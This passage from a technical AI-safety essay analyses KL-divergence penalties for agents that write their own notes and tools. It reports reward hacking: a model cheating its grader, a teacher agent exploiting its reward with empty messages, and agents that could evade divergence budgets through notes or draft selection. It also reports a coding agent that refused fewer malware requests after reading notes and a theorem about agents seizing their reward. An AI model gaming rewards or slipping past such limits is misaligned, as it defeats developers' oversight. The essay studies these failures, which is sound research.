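where B is the gap in expected return between the best and worst available actions. At 0.05 bits, the change can be up to 26% of that gap. In household tasks, the gap at any one decision may be modest. When one available action is to delete a customer's data, B is large, and the limit gives little comfort. For a whole task, the researchers add up the effects over every decision the agent reaches, so many small shifts can also accumulate.

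With no memory, the frozen Qwen3.5-27B model completed 61.2% of the household tasks. It completed 73.4% with every candidate note stored and 96.3% with the filtered collection. Other memory methods on the same frozen model scored from 11.9% to 92.5%. The lowest score may partly reflect how well that method suited the environment. Even so, changing the memory was enough to take the model from failing most tasks to completing nearly all of them.

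### Whether the model was always like this

One could object that nothing drifted in these experiments, because the weights fix how the model responds to every possible context. On this view, Qwen3-Coder would always have refused fewer requests after reading those coding notes, and the same-context divergence of zero is correct because the agent is identical to its reference.

This is true as a claim about the model's function. The Youtu-Agent Team interprets its own results similarly in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, arguing that language models already have the capability to adapt and need only a little practice. The objection is also right about the purpose of a same-context penalty, which is to limit how far training moves a model from its reference, and these experiments involved no training. If the reference would write malware after reading certain notes, one could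 fairly call that a fault in the reference.

But the weights alone don't determine which notes the agent will read. In a control experiment in Training-Free GRPO, when the model was asked directly for lessons, the ones it wrote didn't improve its score. It wrote better lessons after making several attempts and learning which had succeeded, so the useful information came partly from the problems and their answers. Likewise, whether a service agent adopts a rule about refunds depends on which customers it meets and how they rate it. The agent may have been disposed to follow such a rule from the start, before it had the rule.

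The objection also leads to the implausible conclusion that no prompt can ever change a language model's behavior, since a model can play many roles given the right context. Developers who approved a support agent based on how it behaved with one prompt would learn nothing from being told that its later behavior had always been possible, because the agent now acts in a context they didn't test.

The objection is useful as advice about where to intervene. In the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same kind of memories as the other models and gave no unsafe responses, so a harmful memory need not produce harmful behavior. Developers could try to train a model that still makes safe decisions when its notes are bad, then use it as both the agent's starting point and its reference. With frozen weights, the same-context divergence would still be zero, but matching that reference would be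 more reassuring. However, Claude's result in the follow-up came from 40 cases in four areas, and in the tool tests the same model caused harm by reusing its own tools in 40% of cases. A safety reminder did not lower that figure.

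## What a divergence budget over the whole history guarantees

A same-context penalty misses the effect of a note because it compares the agent and the reference with the note already in context. But the agent also sampled the note's tokens, so training software can compare their probabilities under the two models too. The whole-history divergence is the sum of expected per-token KL over everything the agent generates, including its notes, its summaries and the code of its tools. A limit on this total constrains an agent that writes its own context, whether the agent changes its behavior through a note, a tool or its weights.

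### The cost of writing a note

Suppose an agent starts in the approved context m₀, writes a note m, and then gives a response y to a task x. The probability of the pair is the probability of the note times the probability of the response given the note, for the agent and the reference alike. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the divergence K over the whole history is

K = KL( π(m | m₀) ‖ π₀(m | m₀) ) + E[ KL( π(y | m, x) ‖ π₀(y | m, x) ) ], with m sampled from the agent.

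This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The expectation on the right is the same-context divergence, averaged over the notes the agent writes. The term before it is the divergence between the two models in writing the note. A penalty that starts counting only after the note exists omits this term. The same rule applies to longer histories, and Cohen and colleagues point out that the divergence over an agent's lifetime equals the expected sum of its per-step divergences. Both models read the same context at every step, so K can be computed with the same kind of comparison, provided the software counts every token the agent generates.

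A history also contains text that the agent didn't write, such as customers' messages and the output of commands. Tirumala and colleagues write the probability of a history as a product in which the policy's choices alternate with the environment's responses. If the agent and the reference face the same environment, each response has the same probability under both, given the history so far, so these probabilities cancel when one product is divided by the other. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work through this cancellation for a model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Their training method masks out the interpreter's output, which some earlier methods treated as text the model had written. The cancellation holds even when responses are unpredictable, but their method is exact only when the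 code fully determines the output.

The same reasoning applies to tools that an agent builds. Once the code is in the history, a computer runs it the same way whichever model wrote it, so any divergence comes from writing the code and choosing to call it. But if developers tested the reference on simulated customers and the agent serves real ones, K doesn't include the difference between those environments.

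The whole-history divergence also penalizes the use of harmless facts less than the fixed-context divergence does. In the earlier example, a support agent saved a customer's address and copied it onto a shipping label, which added 13.8 nats to the fixed-context divergence. The customer's message containing the address adds nothing to the whole-history divergence, because its probability cancels. If the reference would save the address 90% of the time and the agent always does, writing the note adds ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. Copying the address later adds almost nothing, because the reference is also conditioned on the note.

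### How probable a rare event can become

Take any event that someone could identify by reading the history, such as the agent deleting a customer's account. Let p be its probability under the self-running reference, which is the reference policy left to write and read its own notes, and let q be its probability under the agent. Now sort all possible histories into two groups, those that contain the event and those that don't. Merging outcomes like this can never increase a KL divergence, a result called the data processing inequality, so

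q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ K.

The best argument for the penalty is that the guarantee holds for every event at once, so developers don't have to list the dangerous ones in advance. An agent can't evade the limit by moving a change in behavior into its notes, because writing the notes also counts toward the budget.

The amount of protection depends on the budget. The table shows the highest probability the inequality allows the agent to give an event.

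| Budget K for the whole history | Event with p = 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make an event certain if the reference gives it a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,026. For rarer events, the inequality implies that the agent's probability q is at most (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p), where K is the budget in nats and p is the reference's probability. This limit falls slowly as p shrinks. At 5 nats, it is 41% for a one-in-a-million event and 27% for a one-in-a-billion event.

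Cohen and colleagues write that the KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. That claim seems too strong unless the budget is tiny. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, guaranteeing that its probability stays at or below 1% requires a budget of no more than about 0.08 nats for the entire history. Their experiments allowed 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

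The ceilings are also worst cases. To reach one, an agent must make every history containing the event more probable by the same factor, and every other history less probable by a second shared factor. It can do this if the event depends only on its own tokens. If the event also requires a customer to ask for something unusual, the agent can't change how often customers ask, and the maximum may be much lower than the ceiling.

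Most developers set a penalty coefficient, β, rather than a divergence budget, but the coefficient implies a budget. Suppose the total reward for a history lies between 0 and 1, and training leaves the agent at least as good as the reference on the penalized objective. Then the penalty βK can't exceed the reward the agent has gained, so the divergence K is at most 1/β. That is 10 nats for β = 0.1 and 100 nats for β = 0.01. When Cohen and colleagues used a fixed coefficient, the penalty stopped mattering once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the coefficient to prevent this, the agent never started learning. They instead built a policy network that takes a budget as input and can't exceed it.

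The chain rule also gives a limit on changes in average reward. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, combine it with Pinsker's inequality to show that a model's expected reward on a task changes by at most

B · √( H · D / 2 )

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens and D is the average divergence per token. They measure the divergence from the old model to the new one, but Pinsker's inequality works in either direction, so a whole-history divergence of K limits the change to B · √(K/2). At 2 nats this equals the full range of the reward and rules nothing out. The event inequality remains useful for longer, provided the event is rare enough.

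Either limit applies only to the tasks where the developers measured the divergence. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on a series of reasoning tasks and found that reinforcement learning damaged skills the models had learned earlier, even with the usual KL term. The term measured divergence on the current task's data, but the damage occurred on earlier tasks. A support agent could likewise stay within its budget on the cases used in training and exceed it on others.

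### One payment for 300 refunds

Suppose training has changed only how often the support agent writes a note saying that refunds earn good ratings. The self-running reference writes the note in 1 deployment out of 1,000, and the trained agent writes it in every deployment. Both grant unrequested refunds in 60% of cases when the note is in context and in 1% when it isn't.

Writing the note adds ln(1,000), about 6.9 nats, to the whole-history divergence, and the cases after it add nothing. Over 500 cases, the agent grants about 300 unrequested refunds, compared with 5 under the approved context. The fixed-context divergence is 2.09 nats per case, or about 1,047 nats in total, more than 150 times the whole-history divergence. The whole-history divergence averages 0.014 nats per case, and this average would halve if the agent handled twice as many cases.

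The inequality still holds here, but only as an equality. The reference has a 1-in-1,000 chance of writing the rule and then granting about 300 refunds, and 6.9 nats is just enough to raise that probability to 1.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 has to include every wording of the rule. If the agent varies its wording as the reference does, the note uses 6.9 nats of the divergence budget. If the agent always writes one particular sentence, which the reference uses in 1% of the notes that express the rule, the note uses another 4.6 nats. Training often makes a model's phrasing more uniform, so a note may use well over the minimum of 6.9 nats, though it would still do so only once.

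Penalizing the note only once also changes the agent's incentive to write it. Suppose each unrequested refund raises the reward by 0.1 and β is 0.1. The note leads to 0.59 more refunds per case, which adds 0.059 to the reward, while the whole-history penalty for writing it is about 0.69. The added reward exceeds that penalty by the twelfth case and totals 29.5 after 500 cases. A penalty on the fixed-context divergence would total about 105 over the same 500 cases, and it would exceed the added reward at any number of cases. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a trained model, which used much of its divergence budget early.

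Penalizing a note only once seems right, because an agent that has learned to start a database before running tests shouldn't be penalized every time it uses that knowledge. This is also why the address note incurred such a small penalty. But the whole-history divergence measures how surprising a note is to the reference, which has little to do with how many later decisions the note affects or how much harm they do. A developer who wants the penalty to reflect those things has to add them separately.

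### When the reference drifts by itself

The guarantee compares the agent with the self-running reference, but developers have usually approved the reference's behavior in the approved context. The two behaviors can differ because a reference that keeps notes may write bad ones.

If customers give high ratings for refunds, for example, the reference might write the refund rule in 30% of long deployments. An agent that also wrote it in 30% of deployments would have a whole-history divergence of zero, and one that always wrote it would have a divergence of only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. The budget would do little to prevent refunds in either case, since p is already high.

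If an agent's weights are frozen and the same scaffold runs both, the agent is identical to the self-running reference. SE-Agent, the coding agent that refused far fewer malware requests once it had its notes, therefore had zero divergence over its whole history. Counting the tokens in the notes doesn't change this, because the reference would have written those notes with the same probability.

To use the inequality, developers need to know how often the reference goes wrong when it runs by itself for as long as the agent will, with its own notes and realistic users. Showing that an event is very rare takes many such runs. If an event never occurs in 1,000 independent runs, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A budget of 5 nats would let the agent raise that 0.3% to 91%. The figure of 41% assumes that the event has a one-in-a-million probability under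 the reference, which ordinary testing can't establish.

### Small costs over many sessions

An agent's notes file carries over between sessions, so its history is the whole deployment. If the agent diverges from the reference by 0.1 nats in each of 200 sessions, the total is 20 nats, which is enough to make certain an event that has probability 1 in 485 million under the reference.

A developer who looked at one session at a time could miss a risk that builds up over many sessions. With a budget of 0.1 nats per session, the agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1.2%. If it did so in all 200 sessions, the event would have a 91% chance of happening at least once, compared with 0.02% under the reference. The agent could also use its budget to change one rule gradually, with each version quite likely given the one before it.

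Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. An average of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 20,000 tokens, and a coding agent can easily produce that many tokens in one task. Some training code reports only the per-token average.

Replacing the reference during training makes total divergence harder to control. Xiong and colleagues compare training in rounds with the initial model as a fixed reference to training in which each round's model becomes the reference for the next. The second method limits the size of each update but lets the model move steadily away from where it started. It also gave better results on test problems similar to the training data, so developers have a reason to use it.

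Divergences measured against a moving reference don't simply add up. Suppose each round has a budget of 1 nat. In the first round, the model can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 9.5%. The updated model then becomes the reference, and in the second round another nat can raise the probability to about 68%. A single budget of 2 nats measured from the original model would have allowed only 18%. Making an unusual behavior common takes much less divergence once the reference has adopted it, because most of the divergence comes from how rarely the original model produced it.

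### Choosing among drafts

The sum over tokens equals the true divergence only if the scaffold keeps whatever the model samples. Suppose the scaffold samples 16 drafts of a note from the model, scores them and saves the best. If the model has the same weights as the reference, the log-ratio is zero for every token of every draft. But the saved notes no longer follow the reference's distribution, because the scaffold selected them by score.

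Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that keeping the best of n samples produces a divergence of at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 drafts. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If there are two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely produces the same output twice, which is probably the case for notes of more than a few words.

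The bound follows from the drafts' ranks, where a draft's rank is the share of the reference's drafts that it outscores. For a single draft, the rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n drafts, the density at rank v is n·vⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence from this density to the uniform one is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Going from ranks back to texts can't increase the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the data processing inequality in this way and derives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

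Divergence from repeated selection adds up across rounds, as it does across sessions. Beirami and colleagues show that when a model generates a response in blocks and keeps the best of n candidates for each block, the bound on divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. Their proof uses the chain rule, so it also applies to an agent that revises its notes in rounds. Keeping the best of 16 drafts in each of ten rounds can produce up to 18.4 nats of divergence, and a penalty computed from token probabilities would include none of it.

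Selection can make an unlikely note much more likely to appear if the scorer favors it, but it can't produce a note that the model would never write. If the reference model writes the refund rule in 1 draft out of 1,000 and the scorer always ranks that draft highest, the rule has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten rounds with one draft each. With 16 drafts per round, or 160 in total, the chance rises to about 15%.

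Developers may select among agents without thinking of it as selection, for example by running several copies and keeping the memory of the most successful one, or by restarting an agent whose notes seem unhelpful. If they later train a model on the notes they kept, its weights change and a token-level penalty will start to register the difference. Until then, they have to record how many candidates they rejected and count the divergence from selection toward the budget themselves.

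The accounting also depends on whether the agent or the scaffold selects the draft. If the agent reads all 16 drafts and writes out its choice, the choice is part of the history and the chain rule covers it. If the scaffold chooses, one could argue that the self-running reference should have the same scaffold, so that the selection belongs to the shared environment and cancels out of the divergence. This accounting is consistent, but it makes the selector part of the reference p. Developers would then have to test the reference with the selector running, because the results of tests without it would no longer apply.

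### A cap on whole histories or on each step

Quantilizers limit the probability of rare events more strictly, because no option can become more than 1/f times as probable as it is in the base distribution. Here f is the fraction earlier called q, because q now means the probability of an event.

A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among whole histories can make any event in them at most ten times as probable as it is under the reference, however long the histories are. A one-in-a-million event could therefore rise to at most one in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. An agent limited only by a KL budget of 2.3 nats could raise the same event to about 20%, by staying very close to the reference in most histories and departing from it sharply in the rest.

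The cap would also limit how often the agent writes the refund rule. The reference writes it in 1 deployment out of 1,000, so a 0.1-quantilizer over whole deployments would write it in at most 1 out of 100, whether 50 cases followed or 5,000.

Capping each step separately gives a much weaker guarantee. If each step can multiply a probability by up to 1/f, then T steps can multiply the probability of a complete history by up to (1/f)ᵀ. Suppose an agent reaches a harmful rule through six successive edits, each with a probability of 10% under the reference, so that the full sequence has a probability of one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to each edit could make every edit certain, and therefore the harmful rule too. Choosing the best of 16 drafts can likewise make a draft up to 16 times as probable in each round, and a sequence of ten up to 16¹⁰ times, or about a trillion. This compounding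 is relevant to the weakness in repeated games that MIRI acknowledges. Compounding is less serious when an event takes only one unusual step, since the cap on that step still holds.

The essay *when to use quantilization* defends a quantilizer's reliance on its base distribution by arguing that people may leave some failures out of a reward function, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible when the base distribution consists of human actions, but less so when it comes from a language model that has been running on its own notes for months, because its frequent mistakes may be ones nobody has seen.

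Capping whole histories is also hard in practice. A quantilizer has to compare complete histories before choosing one, and a support agent can't serve 500 real customers, discard the result and try again. It could rank simulated deployments instead, but the cap would then hold only as far as the simulated customers behaved like real ones.

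## The reference policy in contexts it has not seen before

A divergence budget keeps a harmful event rare only if the reference policy makes that event very unlikely. Developers can check this for ordinary prompts, but an agent that writes its own notes and tools can produce contexts unlike anything in the reference's training data. The reference still assigns a probability to every action in those contexts, and the penalty uses these probabilities whether or not they are sensible.

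Cohen and colleagues argue that a reference trained by imitation is a poor safeguard in contexts it has not seen before. They consider an agent trained with a KL penalty toward an imitator, which is trained to predict a trusted policy, such as a group of people whose behavior is acceptable. Developers want the agent to stay close to the trusted policy, but they can only measure its divergence from the imitator.

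### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The KL divergence from the agent to the people the imitator learned from can be large even when the agent and those people each have a small divergence to the imitator. Suppose the imitator learned from engineers who never delete a failing test, but it gives deletion a probability of 1%. The divergence from the engineers to the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If the agent also deletes tests 1% of the time, its divergence to the imitator is zero, but its divergence to the engineers is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do.

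Ordinary training does little to remove that last 1%. A predictive model learns from samples of what people did, so its loss rises sharply when it gives low probability to something they did, but very little when it leaves some probability on something they never do. The KL penalty is averaged over the agent's own samples, and reinforcement learning can concentrate those samples on the actions that kept this leftover probability. As in the first example of a failing test, an agent could raise the probability of deletion from 1% to 50%, which would add about 1.6 nats to the KL divergence.

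A careful imitator should also assign more probability to strange behavior when a situation is new. A Bayesian imitator weights many hypotheses about the people it imitates by how well each predicted their past actions, then averages the predictions. If two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far and disagree only about what comes next, the data can't favor either.

An agent can use this, as in an invented example where an imitator has two hypotheses about its teacher. With probability 0.999 the teacher leaves a turn blank 1% of the time, and with probability 0.001 the teacher never writes anything. An agent that leaves every turn blank diverges from the imitator by 4.5 nats on its first turn, 2.3 on the second, 0.09 on the third and 0.001 on the fourth. The divergence falls because the imitator treats the agent's blank turns as evidence about the teacher and comes to expect more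 of them. However long the conversation lasts, the total stays below ln(1,000), about 6.9 nats. The refund note also added to the divergence only once, but here the agent never writes down a rule.

### A bound that doesn't depend on the people

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues extends this reasoning to an imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. In this idealized method, called Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a program, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Simple behavior therefore starts with the most weight. Call this imitator ξ, and suppose that an event E has just happened for the first time. Then for any value v below the best expected utility the agent could achieve, some policy π does better than v and satisfies

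KL( π ‖ ξ ) < ln 2 · [ C(U) + C(E) + C( v · ξ(h) ) + d ]

where C is the length in bits of the shortest program for the item in parentheses. Cohen and colleagues write K for this length, but K already stands for the whole-history divergence here. They also divide by log 2 where this version multiplies by it. The last step of their proof supports the version above, which is about half as large when both use natural logarithms.

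- **C(U)** is the length of a program that computes the agent's utility. If utility is the sum of the rewards, the program is very short.
- **C(E)** is the length of a program that recognizes the event, so it is small for any event with a brief description.
- **C(v · ξ(h))** involves the history so far, h, and the probability ξ(h) that the imitator gave it. A program searching for a good policy needs this product to know when to stop. Because v can take any value below the optimum, one can choose it to make the product a simple number, possibly at some cost in utility.
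- **d** covers a fixed amount of code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. It doesn't depend on the event or on how long the agent will act.

The proof builds the policy and then finds it inside the imitator:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with expected utility above v.
2. Take any program among the imitator's hypotheses and add a condition. Until E happens, the new program behaves like the original, and afterwards it follows the policy that the search found. This adds at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in brackets.
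3. The new program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Both made the same predictions before E, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
4. Do the same for every hypothesis. Together the new programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and after E they all follow the same policy. The imitator must then give any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it.
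5. The log-ratio can never exceed Δ · ln 2, so its average can't either.

These steps don't refer to what the people would do after E, so the bound is the same even if they would never behave like the policy in question. It also covers everything the agent does after E. Cohen and colleagues worry about settings where an agent can only get close to the maximum reward by unsafe means, such as taking control of how people compute its reward. In those settings, a budget larger than the bound doesn't rule out the unsafe policy.

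The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The bound may also be large in practice. A 125-character program is 1,000 bits long, which corresponds to 693 nats, far more than the 10 or 20 nats in the paper's experiment. An agent allowed 0.001 nats per token would need 693,000 tokens to accumulate that much. The theorem is therefore most relevant to long deployments, where the total allowance can become large while the bound stays fixed.

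Replacing KL with another distance measure would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues also analyze a limit on total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability. Under that limit, only actions that maximize expected utility become more probable, even if the reference copies the trusted people perfectly.

### Why more training data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. Training the imitator on more human behavior can allow a looser budget only by including more of the simple events in the data, so that those still unprecedented take longer to describe.

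Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly, eventually more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always a new event. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is simple to describe.

That milestone may come long after any real deployment ends, so this result is less alarming than it first appears. The practical risk depends on whether easily described new situations keep turning up while the agent is running. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

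An agent that writes its own context may be able to create an unfamiliar one itself. It could save a file in a format that no one has used before, or build a tool that prints an unfamiliar kind of report. The theorem allows E to be an event that the agent causes, but its bound counts only the divergence after E, so any divergence from writing the file is additional.

### A teacher who stops talking

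Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which its developers had trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher's turns.

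Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the agent had a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats. Its network read Mixtral's internal activations, adjusted the probability of each possible next token, and set how much of the remaining budget to use on that token. During training, the budget rose gradually from zero to its final value.

The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and blank turns used so few tokens that many more of them fit into a conversation. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish mutual silence, after which further blank turns added little KL. It then used another roughly one-time amount to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or force the student to stay silent,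 but it still used nearly all of it to move the conversation toward silence.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the first agent in each pair.

| Comparison | First agent "better" | First agent "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

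The margins of error are about two to five percentage points, so the ranking is clear, though it relies on a single model as judge.

The researchers also trained the agents further on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence available per token. Blank turns were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A developer who tracked only the per-token average would have seen it halve while the teacher's behavior stayed the same or got worse.

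Cohen and colleagues suspect that these agents are much further from real conversations than from Mixtral. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn a pattern that occurs once in 22,026 conversations into one that occurs in all of them, and they doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. They are guessing about the training data, which they did not measure. The argument is also strongest for an agent that is almost always silent. If only half of an agent's conversations showed the pattern, a rate of one in 22,026 among real teachers would imply a divergence of only about 4.3 nats.

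The KL penalty for silence may be low for another reason. Mixtral's varied training text may include templates or badly formatted transcripts with speaker names followed by nothing. In that case Mixtral would be predicting its data correctly, and the problem would be using general text as a model of good teaching. The agent could exploit either weakness, but the theorem describes only the one in the previous explanation.

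The researchers acknowledge that no one can run Solomonoff induction, as their theory assumes, and they consider both Mixtral and their training process too weak to fully reproduce the predicted failure. The experiment also leaves one step of the argument untested. In theory, a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward is simple because a short program can search for it. In the experiment, silence earned a high reward, but it would be simple whatever reward it earned. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others, so the results describe agents that had found a good strategy.

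### From a conversation to a notes file

The teacher's transcript resembles a notes file in that the agent writes text that both models later read. But the experiment involved no saved memory, so applying its results to self-written notes is an argument by analogy.

The analogy depends on why the reference follows the agent. In the transcript, Mixtral saw several blank turns in a row and predicted another. A note in a new session may contain only one sentence about what to do, with no examples of the agent doing it, so the reference must act on that sentence instead of continuing a pattern. SE-Agent's refusals fell, which suggests that stored text can also change a frozen model's behavior, but it is unclear how much of the fall came from the advice in the notes.

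Cohen and colleagues assume a purely predictive reference policy, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the reference is most often a model already trained to follow instructions. This difference could help or hurt. Such a model might be less likely to continue a pointless silence, but it might also be more likely to obey a note that reads like an instruction.

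Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent one total budget for two sessions and letting it carry only a notes file from the first to the second. They could then run the second session both with the agent's notes and with a blank file. If the analogy holds, the notes would change behavior substantially but add little to that session's same-context divergence. Repeating the test with a predictive reference and an instruction-trained one would show how much the choice of reference matters.

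Work on other tasks supports part of the analogy. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with their base models, giving both the same text at every position. Their predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method, which used no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for another. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that KL also declined over the course of a response for a model trained on human preferences, and attributed this to the model's reliance on the tokens it had already written.

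The Qwen team also let a base model write solutions while a trained model chose the next token wherever their predictions differed most. Changing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. A base model will therefore continue in a direction set by a few tokens from another model. However, accuracy rose gradually as the team allowed more changes, and the large differences between the models' predictions were scattered throughout each solution. The changes were more like a series of small corrections than the teacher's early switch to silence. The behavior was also useful, so the result doesn't show whether a base model follows harmful behavior as readily.

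### When the penalty blocks too much

A sufficiently strong KL penalty can stop an agent from exploiting its reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty cheated its grader in 49.8% of cases under one prompt. With a strong penalty, the model never cheated, but its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's, so it had learned very little. This fits Cohen and colleagues' claim that preventing near-maximal reward requires a fairly tight KL limit. It also shows that some exploits require too much divergence from the reference policy to be worthwhile under a strong penalty.

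A reference can also be far too confident in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose reference was a neural network fitted to expert movements. The network predicted a range of movements in each situation. This range should have widened away from the expert's examples, but it shrank almost to a single point. The penalty on a given difference in average movement is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the width of the reference's range, so making the range 10 times narrower makes the penalty 100 times larger. Training became slow and unstable because the penalty pulled the robots toward poor movements that the reference predicted with great confidence.

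A Bayesian imitator would have been unsure in those situations, while this network was confidently wrong. Language models choose among tokens and don't predict a range of movements, so the formula doesn't carry over directly. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that real references are always too permissive. Depending on the context, a reference might give a harmful action little penalty or penalize a sensible response to something new.

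In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter argued that people can judge outcomes in cases where they can't specify normal behavior. For example, curing malaria deserves a high reward even if it takes steps no person would have thought of, and a penalty for unusual behavior would discourage those steps. Another commenter compared the teacher's silence to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They suggested also measuring KL on summaries of a conversation, where a strange pattern might stand out more than it does token by token, but doubted that a strange summary would always be improbable. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it asks for help when it is uncertain.

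### After a tool returns its output

Tools bring unfamiliar text into the context even when the agent isn't trying to change its own behavior. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that, after a tool call, agents in long training runs often reached contexts where the reference policy gave their actions much lower probability than in text-only contexts. As agents used tools more, these contexts made up a growing share of the training data.

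The engineers separated tokens written after tool calls from those written in text-only contexts. For each group, they tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio between the two models, which measures the size of the largest disagreements. This percentile grew steadily for tokens after tool calls and stayed level or fell for tokens in text-only contexts. Over the same period, the average KL, the reward and the training loss all looked stable.

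An average can easily hide a change of this kind. Suppose the two models assign the same probability to 999 tokens out of 1,000 and have a log-ratio of 5 on the last one. The average log-ratio is 0.005 nats. If the last token's log-ratio rises to 6, the average rises to 0.006, which a developer might not notice. But the average squared ratio of probabilities rises from 23 to 164, and according to Microsoft, the noise in the training updates grows with that average.

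After a tool call, the divergence is large at some tokens, but the average hides this. Developers can find the problem by measuring the tokens after tool calls separately. That would not work for the problem with notes, because the same-context divergence can be small at every token, so no breakdown of it would reveal the problem.

The evidence for Microsoft's explanation is still limited. The engineers reproduced the pattern in a deliberately small experiment with one open-weight model, and they published curves with few exact figures. But they found that restricting what tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports their view that unfamiliar tool output is the cause. They studied unstable training, so the report doesn't show that the agents behaved harmfully.

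Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, found a similar problem in agents that do mathematics by writing and running code. In one example, the agent's tokens had high probabilities in its first turn. Very improbable tokens appeared in the second and third turns, after it had read the code's output, and by the fourth turn it was writing nonsense. The agent's improbable text became part of its context and made the next turn worse. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also reports that mismatches between a model's reasoning and its tools' output accumulate and make training more likely to collapse.

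These results only partly support Microsoft's account. Xue and colleagues compare the agent with a slightly earlier version of itself, as their training algorithm requires, while Microsoft's formula compares it with the reference policy. Tool output can therefore disrupt training even when no fixed reference is involved. Removing attempts with very improbable tokens also failed to stabilize their training, but removing every attempt with a turn that contained neither complete code nor a final answer did stabilize it.

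*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) gives another explanation. It attributes the collapse to control tokens, which mark the structure of a tool call. Reinforcement learning can make these tokens too probable, and the agent then stops producing well-formed calls. Both processes could occur in the same training run. Researchers could tell them apart by holding the format of tool calls fixed and varying only how unfamiliar the returned text is.

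## Which tokens training systems penalize

A divergence budget covers an agent's notes only if the training software counts the tokens the agent generated to write them. Developers choose which tokens to penalize, what context to give the reference policy when it scores them, and whether to sum or average the results. These choices differ among several recent systems that train a language model to write its own memory.

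### A memory rewritten after every chunk

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEMAGENT*, trained a model to answer questions about documents far longer than its context window. Their system, MemAgent, works through a document in steps:

1. The software splits the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the question, its current memory and the next chunk, then writes a new memory of up to 1,024 tokens.
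3. The new memory overwrites the old one, and the model moves on to the next chunk.
4. After the last chunk, the model answers the question from its memory alone.

Each step is a separate conversation, and only the question and the memory carry over. The longest training documents had about 60,000 tokens and required 12 memory updates and one answer. A program gives a correct final answer a reward of 1. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of 16 attempts at the same question from each attempt's reward, then applies the difference to every token in all of that attempt's conversations. A memory from the second chunk can therefore get credit for an answer 11 conversations later.

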